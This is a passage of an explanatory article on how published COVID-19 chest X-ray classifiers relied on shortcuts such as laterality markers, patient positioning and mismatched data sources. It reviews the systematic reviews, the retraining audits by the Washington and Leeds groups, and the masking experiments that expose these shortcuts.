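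The screen tested how well a paper documented its method. For deep-learning papers, the reviewers used the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) and made eight of its items mandatory. Papers that used older machine learning methods had to score at least 6 out of 36 on the Radiomic Quality Score.

Of 254 deep-learning papers, 215 failed, and 110 of those missed at least three mandatory items. The most common gap, in 132 papers, was how the team chose its final model. In addition, 125 papers didn't adequately describe how they prepared the images, and 105 left out details of the training, though many papers had more than one gap. Roberts and colleagues thought that many more papers would have passed if they had stated how they resized, cropped and normalized their images. These details also matter for interpreting heatmaps, because cropping can remove a hospital's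 text marker before the image reaches the network.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their screen also excluded high-quality papers from *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* for poor documentation of the algorithm. They judged each paper on its text alone, even where a linked code repository would have filled the gaps. They concede that CLAIM was harder to satisfy than the other scale, and that some of the excluded preprints might pass in a later version. They argue that the algorithm is the core of such a paper, so they included only work that others could reproduce.

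The reviewers assessed 62 papers for bias and found none of the models fit for clinical use. They had excluded another 258 papers because the documentation was too thin, and they state that exclusion is not a verdict on quality. The University of Cambridge blurred this distinction when it announced that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19. Some of the excluded models may have worked, but a hospital could not have confirmed that from the papers.

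### Missing tests and risk of bias

Of the 37 deep-learning papers documented well enough to pass the screen, 29 had no external test and 30 had no robustness or sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a result holds when the input or settings change. The mirrored X-rays of Wang, Som and colleagues are a simple example. James Rudd, one of the review's senior authors, warned in the University of Cambridge announcement that a model built on one hospital's data might not work in the next town.

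Of the 37 papers, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test sets, so readers couldn't check whether the classes differed in age. Twenty-three gave no confidence intervals, which matter a great deal with so few COVID-19 images. If a network finds 38 of 40 cases, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 99%.

The reviewers then rated each paper's risk of bias with PROBAST, a standard set of questions about prediction models that covers four areas. In the preprint, 54 of 61 papers had a high risk in at least one area, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The table gives the preprint's ratings.

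| Area | Low risk | High or unclear risk | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 55 | Unverified patients in public collections, or controls unlike the COVID-19 patients |
| Predictors | 19 | 42 | Deep-learning features that the reviewers could not identify |
| Outcomes | 24 | 37 | Diagnoses taken on trust from a public dataset |
| Analysis | 10 | 51 | Few COVID-19 patients, or a single internal test set |

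The second row is the most relevant to heatmaps. A predictor is a piece of information that a model uses, such as age in a risk score. For 38 of the 61 papers, Roberts and colleagues could not judge the predictors because a deep network's features are unknown and abstract. A team that publishes a heatmap and says its network relies on ground-glass opacity is claiming to know the predictor. The reviewers treated deep-learning features as unknown in general, so a heatmap would not have improved a paper's rating.

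A high risk of bias means that the study's design could easily have inflated the results, but it doesn't prove that the model fails. Some of the thresholds are also debatable. The reviewers counted fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as a high risk on the sample size question, but they admit that it is hard to tell from the number of training examples whether a deep network will overfit. However, sample size was only one of nine questions about the analysis, and the problems with participants don't depend on it.

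Some papers also compared their model's accuracy with that of RT-PCR, although RT-PCR had often supplied the labels. If RT-PCR misses an infected patient and the model correctly flags that patient, a study with RT-PCR labels counts the model as wrong, so its accuracy figures cannot show that the model is better than RT-PCR.

### Children as controls and Frankenstein datasets

According to the preprint, 16 of the 61 papers used Kermany's X-rays of children as a control group, commonly without mentioning the patients' ages. Michael Roberts said in the University of Cambridge announcement that telling children from adults was all that such a model "could usefully do". This slightly overstates the evidence, since a network that can exploit age may also have learned something about pneumonia.

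Many papers also miscredited Kermany's images, calling them the Mooney dataset after the copy on Kaggle, so a reader comparing two papers might not notice that both used images of the same children.

Repackaging datasets made this worse. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein dataset" for one assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. In one example they give, the makers combined several collections without realizing that one already contained another.

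Suppose collection A has 100 images. Someone adds 50 new ones and releases all 150 as collection B. A third person, unaware of this, merges A and B into collection C, which has 250 files but only 150 different images. A team then sets aside a random fifth of C, 50 files, for testing. About 40 of these files will have a duplicate in C, and for about 32 of them the duplicate will be in the training set. The network will therefore have been trained on almost two thirds of its test images, and it can classify those correctly by memorizing them.

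The same mistake can turn an external test into an internal one. Thirteen of the 61 papers claimed an external test, but one of them tested its model on a collection that, unknown to the team, already included both of the model's training datasets. A heatmap can't reveal such an overlap because it shows how a network handles one image, not which images the network trained on.

A dataset can also contain a shortcut even if it has no duplicate images or images of children. The standard chest X-ray is taken from back to front (PA), but staff often take it from front to back (AP) when patients are too ill to stand. Roberts and colleagues warn that a network may associate severe disease with the view instead of with signs in the lungs. The view affects the appearance of the whole chest, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs would not rule out this shortcut.

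### The BMJ's living review

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered a much wider range of models, including those that use symptoms or blood tests. The *BMJ* published the first version in April 2020 as a living review, which is revised as new papers appear.

The third update, accepted in January 2021, was the last to assess diagnostic models. The team screened 37,421 titles and included 232 models, 75 of them diagnostic models based on medical images. Wynants and colleagues rated all 232 at high or unclear risk of bias. Their main reasons included unrepresentative control patients, a high risk of overfitting and unclear reporting. They still considered two models promising, the Jehi diagnostic model and the 4C mortality score, and wanted other researchers to test both in several groups of patients.

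This assessment of imaging models covers only very early work. The search for the third update ended on 1 July 2020, and the team included no preprints from after 5 May. Roberts and colleagues' search ended in October 2020. The 2021 papers by Okolo's, Mousavi Mojab's, and Wang and Som's teams came out after both searches had closed, so we cannot settle how good they were from either review.

The final version, accepted in July 2022, extends the search to 17 February 2021 and covers 731 new models or validations (tests of an existing model on other patients). The total still includes 75 diagnostic imaging models, but Wynants and colleagues did not reassess them. Tests for the virus had become widely available after the summer of 2020, so the team turned to models that predict who will become infected or seriously ill. Of 606 such prognostic models and validations, 29 had a low risk of bias,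 32 unclear and 545 high. None of the 29 involved diagnostic imaging models, so they are not evidence that any of the 75 was sound.

Only seven of the 29 were new models. The other 22 were validations, all from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre. From the 29, Wynants and colleagues picked out eight models with adequate performance, four of them versions of Qcovid. The figures in the table come from tests on patients outside the development data. The C index is equivalent to the AUC when the outcome is yes or no.

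| Model | What it predicts | Imaging among its predictors | C index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qcovid (four models) | Hospital admission or death from COVID-19 in the general population | None | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| PRIEST | Death or organ support within 30 days | None | 0.80 |
| Carr | Intensive care or death within 14 days | None | 0.79 |
| ISARIC4C Deterioration | Ventilation, critical care or death in hospital | Infiltrates on a chest image | 0.77 |
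| Xie | Death in hospital | Not listed in the review | 0.76 |

So only one of the eight is known to use imaging. Its imaging item, one of eleven predictors, is the presence of infiltrates (abnormal patches in the lungs), which a doctor can record without a classifier. The count is low partly because Wynants and colleagues excluded later prognostic models based on images alone from their review.

These scores are lower than those of the imaging classifiers. Careful studies with thousands of patients produced scores around 0.8 for patients in hospital, while small studies on mixed public images often reported scores close to 1. The comparison is rough because predicting death is a different task from recognizing pneumonia.

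### A review that looked at the heatmaps

López-Cabrera, Orozco-Morales and colleagues (2021) examined published heatmaps in *Current limitations to identify covid-19 using artificial intelligence with chest x-ray imaging*. They listed 18 X-ray studies that used explanation methods, 15 of them with Grad-CAM or its variant Grad-CAM++. They concluded that when a network receives the whole X-ray, or a rectangle around the lungs, the regions that contribute most to its answer appear outside the lungs, and they took this as a sign that the networks were using shortcuts.

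In one study, two radiologists examined the heatmaps and found that the network had focused outside the lungs in half the cases. The network's reported accuracy was 98% with three classes and 100% with two. Its developers recommended training on a much larger dataset, but that would not remove a shortcut if the images for each class still came from separate sources.

Another team compared three kinds of input: the whole X-ray, a rectangle around the lungs, and the lungs cut out along their outline. The heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs with the first two. With the third, the network could use only the lungs, and its performance was lower. López-Cabrera and colleagues infer that the network had previously relied on features unrelated to the disease. That is plausible, although an imperfect outline can also cut away diseased tissue at the edge of a lung, which would also lower performance.

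They also reproduce Grad-CAM heatmaps from a modified version of COVID-Net for three images, one normal, one with pneumonia and one with COVID-19. All three heatmaps highlight areas outside the lungs. Wang, Lin and Wong's audit of the original network was favourable, but the modification or the change of method might explain the different result. Three images are also no better a sample than the four from which Okolo and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about their own network.

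It is harder to tell how common such heatmaps were, because López-Cabrera and colleagues describe no systematic method for choosing the 18 studies and don't count how many had heat outside the lungs. Their general conclusion is too strong, since several of the papers from 2020 and 2021 did show heat over the lungs. The review also has slips, such as describing the AP view as usual for healthy patients and the PA view as usual for those with COVID-19, when the reverse is true.

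Only one of the 18 listed studies that made heatmaps had an external test, compared with 8 of the 37 deep-learning papers reviewed by Roberts and colleagues. Both groups are small and neither is a random sample, but the comparison provides no evidence that teams who published heatmaps tested their models more thoroughly than others.

López-Cabrera and colleagues also cite an external test of COVID-Net on a separate dataset, COVIDGR. The network's accuracy was 93.33% on its own data and 49.76% on the new images. It labelled almost every image as COVID-19, with a sensitivity of 99.29% and a specificity of 0.23%, so it would have cleared about two of every 1,000 uninfected people. On a test set of only COVID-19 patients, like the Hannover images that Okolo and colleagues used, it would have looked nearly perfect.

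This is the clearest case in these reviews of a favourable explanation alongside a failed test. However, López-Cabrera and colleagues give only summary figures and don't specify which version of COVID-Net the testers used, so the inventors may have audited a somewhat different network.

### Use in hospitals

The reviewers studied papers rather than hospital practice, so they can't establish how many hospitals used an imaging classifier or whether any used COVID-Net. López-Cabrera and colleagues cite a report that progress in classifying COVID-19 X-rays had little or no value in clinical practice, and they say developers must still show a benefit in the clinical workflow.

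In the third update of their review, Wynants and colleagues found that doctors could use 72 of 208 newly developed prediction models of all kinds as ready-made tools, including 27 as web calculators. They advised against routine use of any of these until independent researchers had tested them on other patients.

Wynants and colleagues found prediction models in clinical use that had no scientific publication. They also found web calculators whose developers had launched them while the manuscript was still under review and would not share the manuscript on request. They don't report how many of these models they found or whether any used images. Outside researchers can't check the training data, test results or heatmaps of an unpublished model.

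## Audits of retrained classifiers on images from other hospitals

The reviewers worked from published papers, so they could point to a likely shortcut but couldn't show that a network used it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of Leeds trained typical COVID-19 classifiers themselves and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Performance fell sharply when the training images came from the usual public collections. Both groups also used heatmaps to look for faults.

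### Rebuilding a typical classifier

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited networks they had built from other teams' descriptions. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that they did this because teams tended to publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and training involves chance, so the same directions can produce many different networks. The group therefore designed one network to represent dozens of studies, then varied it, and audited hundreds of networks in all. They posted a preprint in October 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

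An audit of this kind tests a method of building models, not any particular published model. If the retrained classifiers have a fault, other networks built the same way probably have it too, but a team that prepared its images more carefully might have avoided it. DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used such models to treat patients. The university's Allen School (2021) reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research.

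DeGrave and colleagues mainly used DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network that several other COVID-19 teams had chosen. They started from a version trained on ImageNet and gave it 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for the findings labelled in ChestX-ray14. They trained it on several random splits of the data, keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of each split.

They assembled two datasets. Dataset I followed the usual mixture, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 images from Cohen's repository, 312 of which showed COVID-19. A program that labeled every image from Cohen's repository positive and every NIH image negative would have been wrong on only 96 of the 112,528 images.

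Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 96,270 negatives were from PadChest, collected at a single hospital, and its 1,596 positives were from BIMCV-COVID-19+, collected at several hospitals in the region. The two collections shared a research team but covered different periods, and each supplied only one class.

### The fall in performance

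The team tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. The table gives the preprint's average AUCs. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, the last column gives the share of performance above 0.5 that was lost on the other dataset.

| Training images | Internal AUC | External AUC | Above-chance performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (NIH and Cohen) | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
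| Dataset II (Valencia) | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

The result in the second row surprised the team, who had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. Using a single region evidently doesn't help much if the images of infected and uninfected patients still come from separate collections.

A drop like this could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. Large networks might be especially prone to learning quirks of their training data, so they also tried a smaller network and a simple statistical model, but the gap didn't shrink.

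The other possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Journals and teaching sites prefer X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive X-rays there may have looked clear. The team retrained the network on Valencia images, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, still far below the internal AUC of 0.973.

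These checks leave shortcuts as the most likely explanation, though not the only one. A network could learn how real haze looks on one group of scanners and then miss it in images with different contrast. The team also couldn't identify the shortcut from the AUCs, so it looked inside the networks.

### What Expected Gradients marked

They made their heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which gives every pixel its own value. The method compares the X-ray with many reference images, in this case COVID-19-negative images from the training data. It blends the X-ray with a reference image in varying proportions and measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way:

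$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $i$ is a pixel, and $f$ is the network's output. The reference image $x'$ comes from the set $D$. The proportions of the blend are set by $\alpha$, a random number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many references and blends.

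In a simple example, an image has only two pixels, one in a printed marker and one in the lung, and the network's output is 3 × marker + 1 × lung. The pixels' brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.6 in the X-ray, and 0.1 and 0.4 in the single reference image. The gradients are always 3 and 1, so the marker's attribution is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 and the lung's is 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2. These add up to 2.6, the difference between the outputs for the X-ray (3.3) and the reference (0.7).

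An Expected Gradients heatmap explains why an X-ray scores differently from typical negative images. It gives each pixel its own value, so a letter on the X-ray and the tissue beside it can have different colours, whereas one Grad-CAM cell may cover both. The heatmap still can't show whether a highlighted pixel in the lung reflects haze or a scanner's contrast setting.

Some of the heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections, and arrows that appeared only in Cohen's images. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one COVID-19 image the heat was strongest in the bottom corners, and in another the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm.

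The preprint's supplement shows 60 heatmaps, 15 from each of the four collections. The team also sorted 100 random X-rays from each dataset by hand, according to whether they had a marker and whether the heatmap highlighted it. Okolo and colleagues had relied on four images. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Janizek said in the Allen School announcement.

Heat outside the lungs can mean that the network uses a shortcut or that the heatmap is wrong. DeGrave's team suspected a shortcut and tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's output. They took 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels highlighted most strongly with the matching pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The test is weak, since many random pixels would have fallen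 on parts of the image that hardly matter, but the papers from 2020 and 2021 discussed earlier hadn't reported even this check.

### Turning negative images into positive ones

Because a heatmap explains only one image at a time, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to find out what distinguished the positive and negative images as groups. A CycleGAN learns to convert images of one kind into another without matched pairs. One network turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and a second did the reverse. Two more networks, the discriminators, were trained to distinguish converted images from real ones, and the converters learned to produce images that the discriminators classified as real.

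On its own, this contest would let a converter ignore the patient and produce any convincing COVID-19 image. The training therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover the original after a round trip. If $G$ converts negatives to positives and $F$ converts them back, the penalty for a negative image $X$ is

$$\lVert F(G(X))-X\rVert_1$$

the sum of the differences in brightness between the original and the restored pixels, with a matching term for positive images. It encourages the converter to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what separates the two groups.

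The CycleGAN made the lungs more opaque when it turned a negative image into a positive one and clearer when it did the reverse. A radiologist would expect these changes, and they show that the images contained real signs a network could learn. The CycleGAN also often added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders, perhaps because the collections differed in how patients stood.

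The team then gave the converted images to the classifiers. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 in Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 in Dataset II. An AUC of 0.14 means that an originally positive image scored higher than an originally negative one only 14% of the time, so the conversion had mostly reversed the classifiers' predictions.

The classifiers must therefore have relied largely on what the CycleGAN changed. But it had changed lungs, letters and borders together, so the team had to change one thing at a time to tell whether the classifiers relied on signs of disease or on shortcuts.

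### Swapping the markers

The auditors took one COVID-19 image and one negative image in which the heatmaps highlighted the laterality markers, swapped the markers, and changed nothing else. A network that relied on the lungs should have produced nearly the same outputs after the swap.

The preprint reports the network's output in log odds. For a probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log odds $z$ are their natural logarithm, so the conversion back is

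$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network initially gave the negative image log odds of −13.86 for COVID-19, which is a probability of $1/(1+e^{13.86})$, or about one in a million. With the small printed marker from the other image, the log odds rose to −0.01, or a probability of 49.8%.

The output for the positive image changed less. Its score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which lowered the predicted probability from 99.995% to 98.8% and the odds from about 22,000:1 to 79:1. The image stayed firmly positive because of other features, which may have been signs of disease or other shortcuts.

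Pasting any patch into an image alters it and may leave an unnatural edge, so the scores might have changed whatever the team had swapped. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images. They calculated the p-value as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random patches and $r$ is the number with a larger effect than the marker. The p-value was 0.005 for the negative image, so four random patches had a larger effect, and 0.000999 for the positive image, so none did.

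The team also tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to reach the top border in COVID-19 images and sit slightly lower in the others. Copying the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners raised the score in both X-rays they tried. The table lists all four edits, with the number of random patches calculated from the p-values.

| Edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
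|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image, marker from the positive one | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image, marker from the negative one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image, shoulders moved up | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Another negative image, shoulders moved up | −8.75 to −3.33 | 0.02% to 3.5% | 6 of 1,000 |

None of the four edits moved a score across 50%, although the first came as close as possible. The edits show that markers and shoulders can strongly influence the network, but there are too few images to tell how often a marker determines the result.

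DeGrave and colleagues also swapped markers that the heatmaps had not highlighted, in one negative and one positive image. The swaps changed the log odds by only 0.01 and 0.09, no more than random patches would have. In this small test, Expected Gradients correctly distinguished the markers that affected the model's output from those that didn't.

### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

Researchers usually check doubtful accuracy figures by testing the classifier on images from another hospital. This exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts keep working, so a classifier can pass an external test without recognising the disease.

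Networks trained to predict the patient's sex, or whether the X-ray was an AP or PA view, had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher in every internal and external test. Neither feature is a sign of COVID-19, but these results suggest that a COVID-19 classifier could use either one at a new hospital. If more men than women were infected at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relied partly on recognising men would gain a little accuracy at both.

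The preprint's patient figures allow a rough estimate of how much a classifier could gain from using patient sex. Women appear in 35.8% of the images from Cohen's repository and 43.5% of the NIH images. In the Valencia data, they appear in 43.2% of the positives and 50.9% of the negatives. If all the other images show men, a program that answers "COVID-19" for every man has an AUC of about 0.54 in both datasets. An external test would not expose this shortcut, but the shortcut would explain very little of an AUC of 0.76.

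In Valencia, 58.1% of the positive images were AP views, compared with 4.7% of the negatives, so a program that used only the view would reach an AUC of about 0.77 there. In Dataset I, AP views were less common in Cohen's repository (26%) than in the NIH collection (40%), so the same rule would do worse than guessing. A network that relies on the view therefore benefits at a new hospital only if the view is linked to COVID-19 in the same direction there. In these data the link was reversed, so relying on the view would have lowered the external AUC.

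The patient's position is a better candidate for a shortcut that still worked on images from other hospitals. The team averaged all the images in each dataset and found that the differences in positioning between positives and negatives were similar in both.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The networks lost about half of their performance at the new hospital, and shortcuts that work in both places may account for some of the rest. The conclusion is a reasonable inference, but they didn't work out how much the surviving shortcuts contributed, and some of the lost performance may have come from real signs that looked different on other equipment. Based on these results, they want explanation methods to be a prerequisite for clinical use, in addition to external tests.

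Their advice on data is easier to act on. They told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both infected and uninfected patients. Janizek added that changing a network's design had made little difference in their experiments, while better data had made a large difference. The Leeds group's two studies allow a rough comparison, since the first used networks trained on public images and the second used ones trained on British hospital records.

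### Public images tested in Leeds

For *The Pitfalls of Using Open Data to Develop Deep Learning Solutions* (2022), Harkness, Hall and colleagues retrained three published designs, COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They used COVIDx, the public dataset that the COVID-Net team had assembled from five collections.

An initial examination of the dataset found several possible shortcuts. Images in one of the COVID-19 collections consistently had disk-shaped markers. Almost all the X-rays of children were in the non-COVID pneumonia group. Image sizes also differed by collection, from 299 by 299 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, and resizing them to a common size can leave traces that a network could learn.

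The pneumonia labels were also unreliable. COVIDx took 4,305 pneumonia images from an RSNA collection that marked any pneumonia-like opacity, and only 264 of them (6.13%) had a pneumonia label in the original NIH data. The exact percentage is uncertain because a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Still, many of these patients probably had something other than pneumonia, which may have made them easier to tell apart from COVID-19 patients.

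The team tested the networks on held-out COVIDx images and on two other sets. The external set combined 1,096 COVID-19 images from one public collection with 1,995 others from a second. The hospital set came entirely from Leeds and contained X-rays from 611 patients with COVID-19, 299 with other pneumonia and 459 without pneumonia.

| Network | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on the external set | Accuracy in Leeds |
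|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

A program that labelled every image "COVID-19" would have been right on 35% of the external set and 45% of the Leeds set. None of the three networks was more accurate than that on the Leeds set. Harkness and colleagues had expected a small drop on images from new sources, but they consider the drop they found too severe to be due to the change of source alone. They also point out that the external set was harder than COVIDx because its patients without pneumonia had various other lung conditions.

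Clinical reviewers then looked at 500 Grad-CAM heatmaps from the COVIDx test images, on which the networks had done well. They reported that the heatmaps tended to highlight clinically irrelevant features, often bone and soft tissue. One heatmap came from an image that DarkCovidNet had correctly classified as COVID-19 with a probability of 93.8%.

Grad-CAM could therefore reveal a problem in these networks, despite its coarse grid, when people looked at enough heatmaps. But the team didn't report how many heatmaps had misplaced heat and, unlike DeGrave's team, didn't edit the highlighted areas to test whether the networks depended on them. The result is more persuasive because it agrees with the failure in Leeds and with the off-lung heat that Wang, Som and colleagues had found in DarkCovidNet.

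COVIDx also has shortcuts that Grad-CAM would be unlikely to reveal. The 2023 study *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, the positives and negatives differed in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals showed no such differences. Sharpness and contrast affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so heat over the lungs wouldn't rule out either shortcut.

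### Ten designs trained on hospital records

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on the UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. They used 20,515 X-rays (8,337 positive) from 25 hospital centres, and left out all images from the Leeds area so that Leeds could serve as an external test. An X-ray counted as positive if the patient tested positive by RT-PCR between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it.

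Infected and uninfected patients came from one national collection, so identifying an image's source could help a network much less. Some confounding may have remained, since the team counted every X-ray from before 2019 as negative and older images may look different.

They tested the networks on 824 other images from the national database, 11,204 from Leeds and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The Granada images are the COVIDGR dataset. In an earlier test on that dataset, COVID-Net had labelled almost everyone as infected. The table gives the AUC of the three strongest designs overall, of COVID-Net and of the weakest design.

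| Design | National database | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception Net | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| XVITCOS | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| SSL-AM | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| COVID-Net | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Residual attention network | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The AUCs barely changed between the national database and Leeds. The internal AUCs, however, were lower than in most earlier studies. The best of these networks reached 0.75, whereas many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, and DeGrave's copies had reached 0.99. This would be expected if the earlier scores had depended largely on the source of the images. The comparison isn't exact, because patients, labels and training also differed between the studies.

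At the standard threshold of 50%, Xception Net detected 65% of the infected patients in Leeds, but only 34% of the X-rays it flagged belonged to infected patients. Many of the mistakes involved other kinds of pneumonia. When the team removed patients with those pneumonias from a subset of the Leeds data, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. This suggests that the network responded to lung disease but distinguished poorly between kinds of pneumonia.

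The lower results in Granada also have several possible causes. The hospital used a much shorter window around the RT-PCR test, and 76 of its 426 positive X-rays looked normal to radiologists. Xception Net missed 99% of these. It also missed about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. Much of the problem was therefore disease that showed faintly or not at all on the X-rays.

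The X-ray view may have contributed. In the British training data, 83% of positive images and 65% of negative ones were AP, and Xception Net raised more false alarms on AP images than on PA images in Leeds. All the Granada images were PA, so a network that had partly learned to associate AP with COVID-19 could not have used the view to tell positive images from negative ones there. However, patients who need an AP X-ray are often sicker, so their lungs may look more like those of COVID-19 patients.

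### Grad-CAM beside a finer method

The Leeds group used Grad-CAM and gradient backpropagation to make heatmaps for X-rays that Xception Net had correctly identified as COVID-19. Gradient backpropagation measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, so its heatmaps are much finer than Grad-CAM's.

Grad-CAM consistently highlighted regions the researchers considered clinically relevant, especially the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports for giving drugs, and printed annotations. Grad-CAM's cells are too coarse to separate a wire from the lung behind it, and a 2020 paper that relied on Grad-CAM alone might have called the network sound.

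The researchers describe the devices and annotations only as possible shortcuts. They examined just one network this way, and only its correct positive results. They don't report how many maps highlighted a device. They also didn't remove a wire from an image and measure the change in the output, so their evidence is weaker than that from the marker swap.

In their results, they list the edges of the heart among the clinically relevant regions. In the discussion, they treat the same heat as evidence that the network may have used the view as a shortcut, because the heart's outline varies greatly between AP and PA images. DeGrave's team had classed the outline as a suspicious region from the start. Someone who saw heat there on a single heatmap could reach either conclusion, and would need an experiment to decide between them.

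### Training on the lung region

Researchers often crop X-rays to the lungs, hoping to remove shortcuts. The Leeds group tested this with their three best designs. A separate network outlined the lungs, and the group cropped each image to the smallest rectangle containing both outlines. They then retrained the classifiers on the cropped images.

Cropping the images didn't improve the results in Leeds, where Xception Net's AUC was 0.77 with cropped images and 0.78 with full ones. In Granada, two of the three designs did slightly better with cropping. The group checked the crops by eye and found the lungs intact, so they suspect that the small loss in Leeds came from removing useful shortcuts such as annotations, but the difference is too small for this to be more than a guess.

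Xception Net was wrong about patients with other kinds of pneumonia 51% of the time when trained on cropped images and 40% of the time when trained on full ones. The paper is inconsistent here, because it takes another comparison as a sign that cropping may help separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Cropping also increased the network's false alarms on AP images, so it hadn't removed whatever made the network mistake those images for COVID-19.

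Cropping images to a rectangle around the lungs removes letters in the corners but keeps the heart, ribs and any wires or tubes that cross the chest. The finer heatmaps of the classifier trained on cropped images still highlighted medical devices.

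## Experiments that hide the lungs or hide everything else

DeGrave's team edited markers and shoulders in a handful of X-rays. Other researchers blacked out a region in every image of a dataset, trained classifiers on what was left and measured how well they did. Some hid the lungs. If a classifier can still tell the classes apart, it can score highly on that dataset without using any sign of disease in the lungs. Others hid everything except the lungs, hoping to remove shortcuts such as printed letters, shoulders and image borders.

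If a network scores highly on images with the lungs hidden, the dataset must contain other cues that predict the diagnosis. A high score on that dataset therefore can't show that a network has learned the disease. A network trained on whole images may still have used the lungs, because its training images included them.

### Naming the source without the lungs

The earliest experiment of this kind on COVID-19 X-rays appeared in April 2020. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) used images from four public collections: Cohen's repository (then 144 frontal X-rays), the NIH database, Kermany's images of children, and CheXpert (224,316 X-rays). They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square of 300 by 300 pixels over the middle, which covers 69% of a square image. They then trained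 AlexNet, an older and fairly simple convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from.

Maguolo and Nanni measured how well the network told each pair of collections apart. The AUCs ranged from 0.928, for Cohen's images against the NIH's, to 0.999. Smaller squares gave almost the same results. When they used the smallest square, they also evened out the contrast and trimmed the images to similar proportions so that the network couldn't rely on either. The lowest AUC was still 0.921.

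The black square left some lung visible at the edges, where COVID-19 often shows. Those signs of disease can't explain much of the result, because the network separated NIH images from CheXpert images with an AUC of at least 0.990, and both collections predate the pandemic.

Cohen's images were the hardest to recognise. With the largest square, the network picked the right collection for only 88 of the 144. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that Cohen's collection, unlike the others, has no distinctive look because doctors from all over the world contributed to it.

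Roberts and colleagues also cite the paper for an AUC of 0.68 in "diagnosing" COVID-19 without the lungs. That figure comes from a second experiment, which measured how well a network could tell Cohen's collection from an unfamiliar one, rather than diagnosis in the usual sense. Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to separate Cohen's images from those of two other collections, apparently with the centre still blacked out. They then tested it on held-back Cohen images and a third collection that was not used in training. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was the NIH's, 0.62 when it was CheXpert, and 0.36 or 0.42 when it was Kermany's images of children, depending on how they divided Cohen's images.

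The drop from above 0.92 to 0.68 or less suggests that the network had mostly learned to recognise the negative collections. Given images from a new negative collection, it labelled nearly all of them as Cohen's. A COVID-19 classifier that did the same would label most patients at a new hospital as infected.

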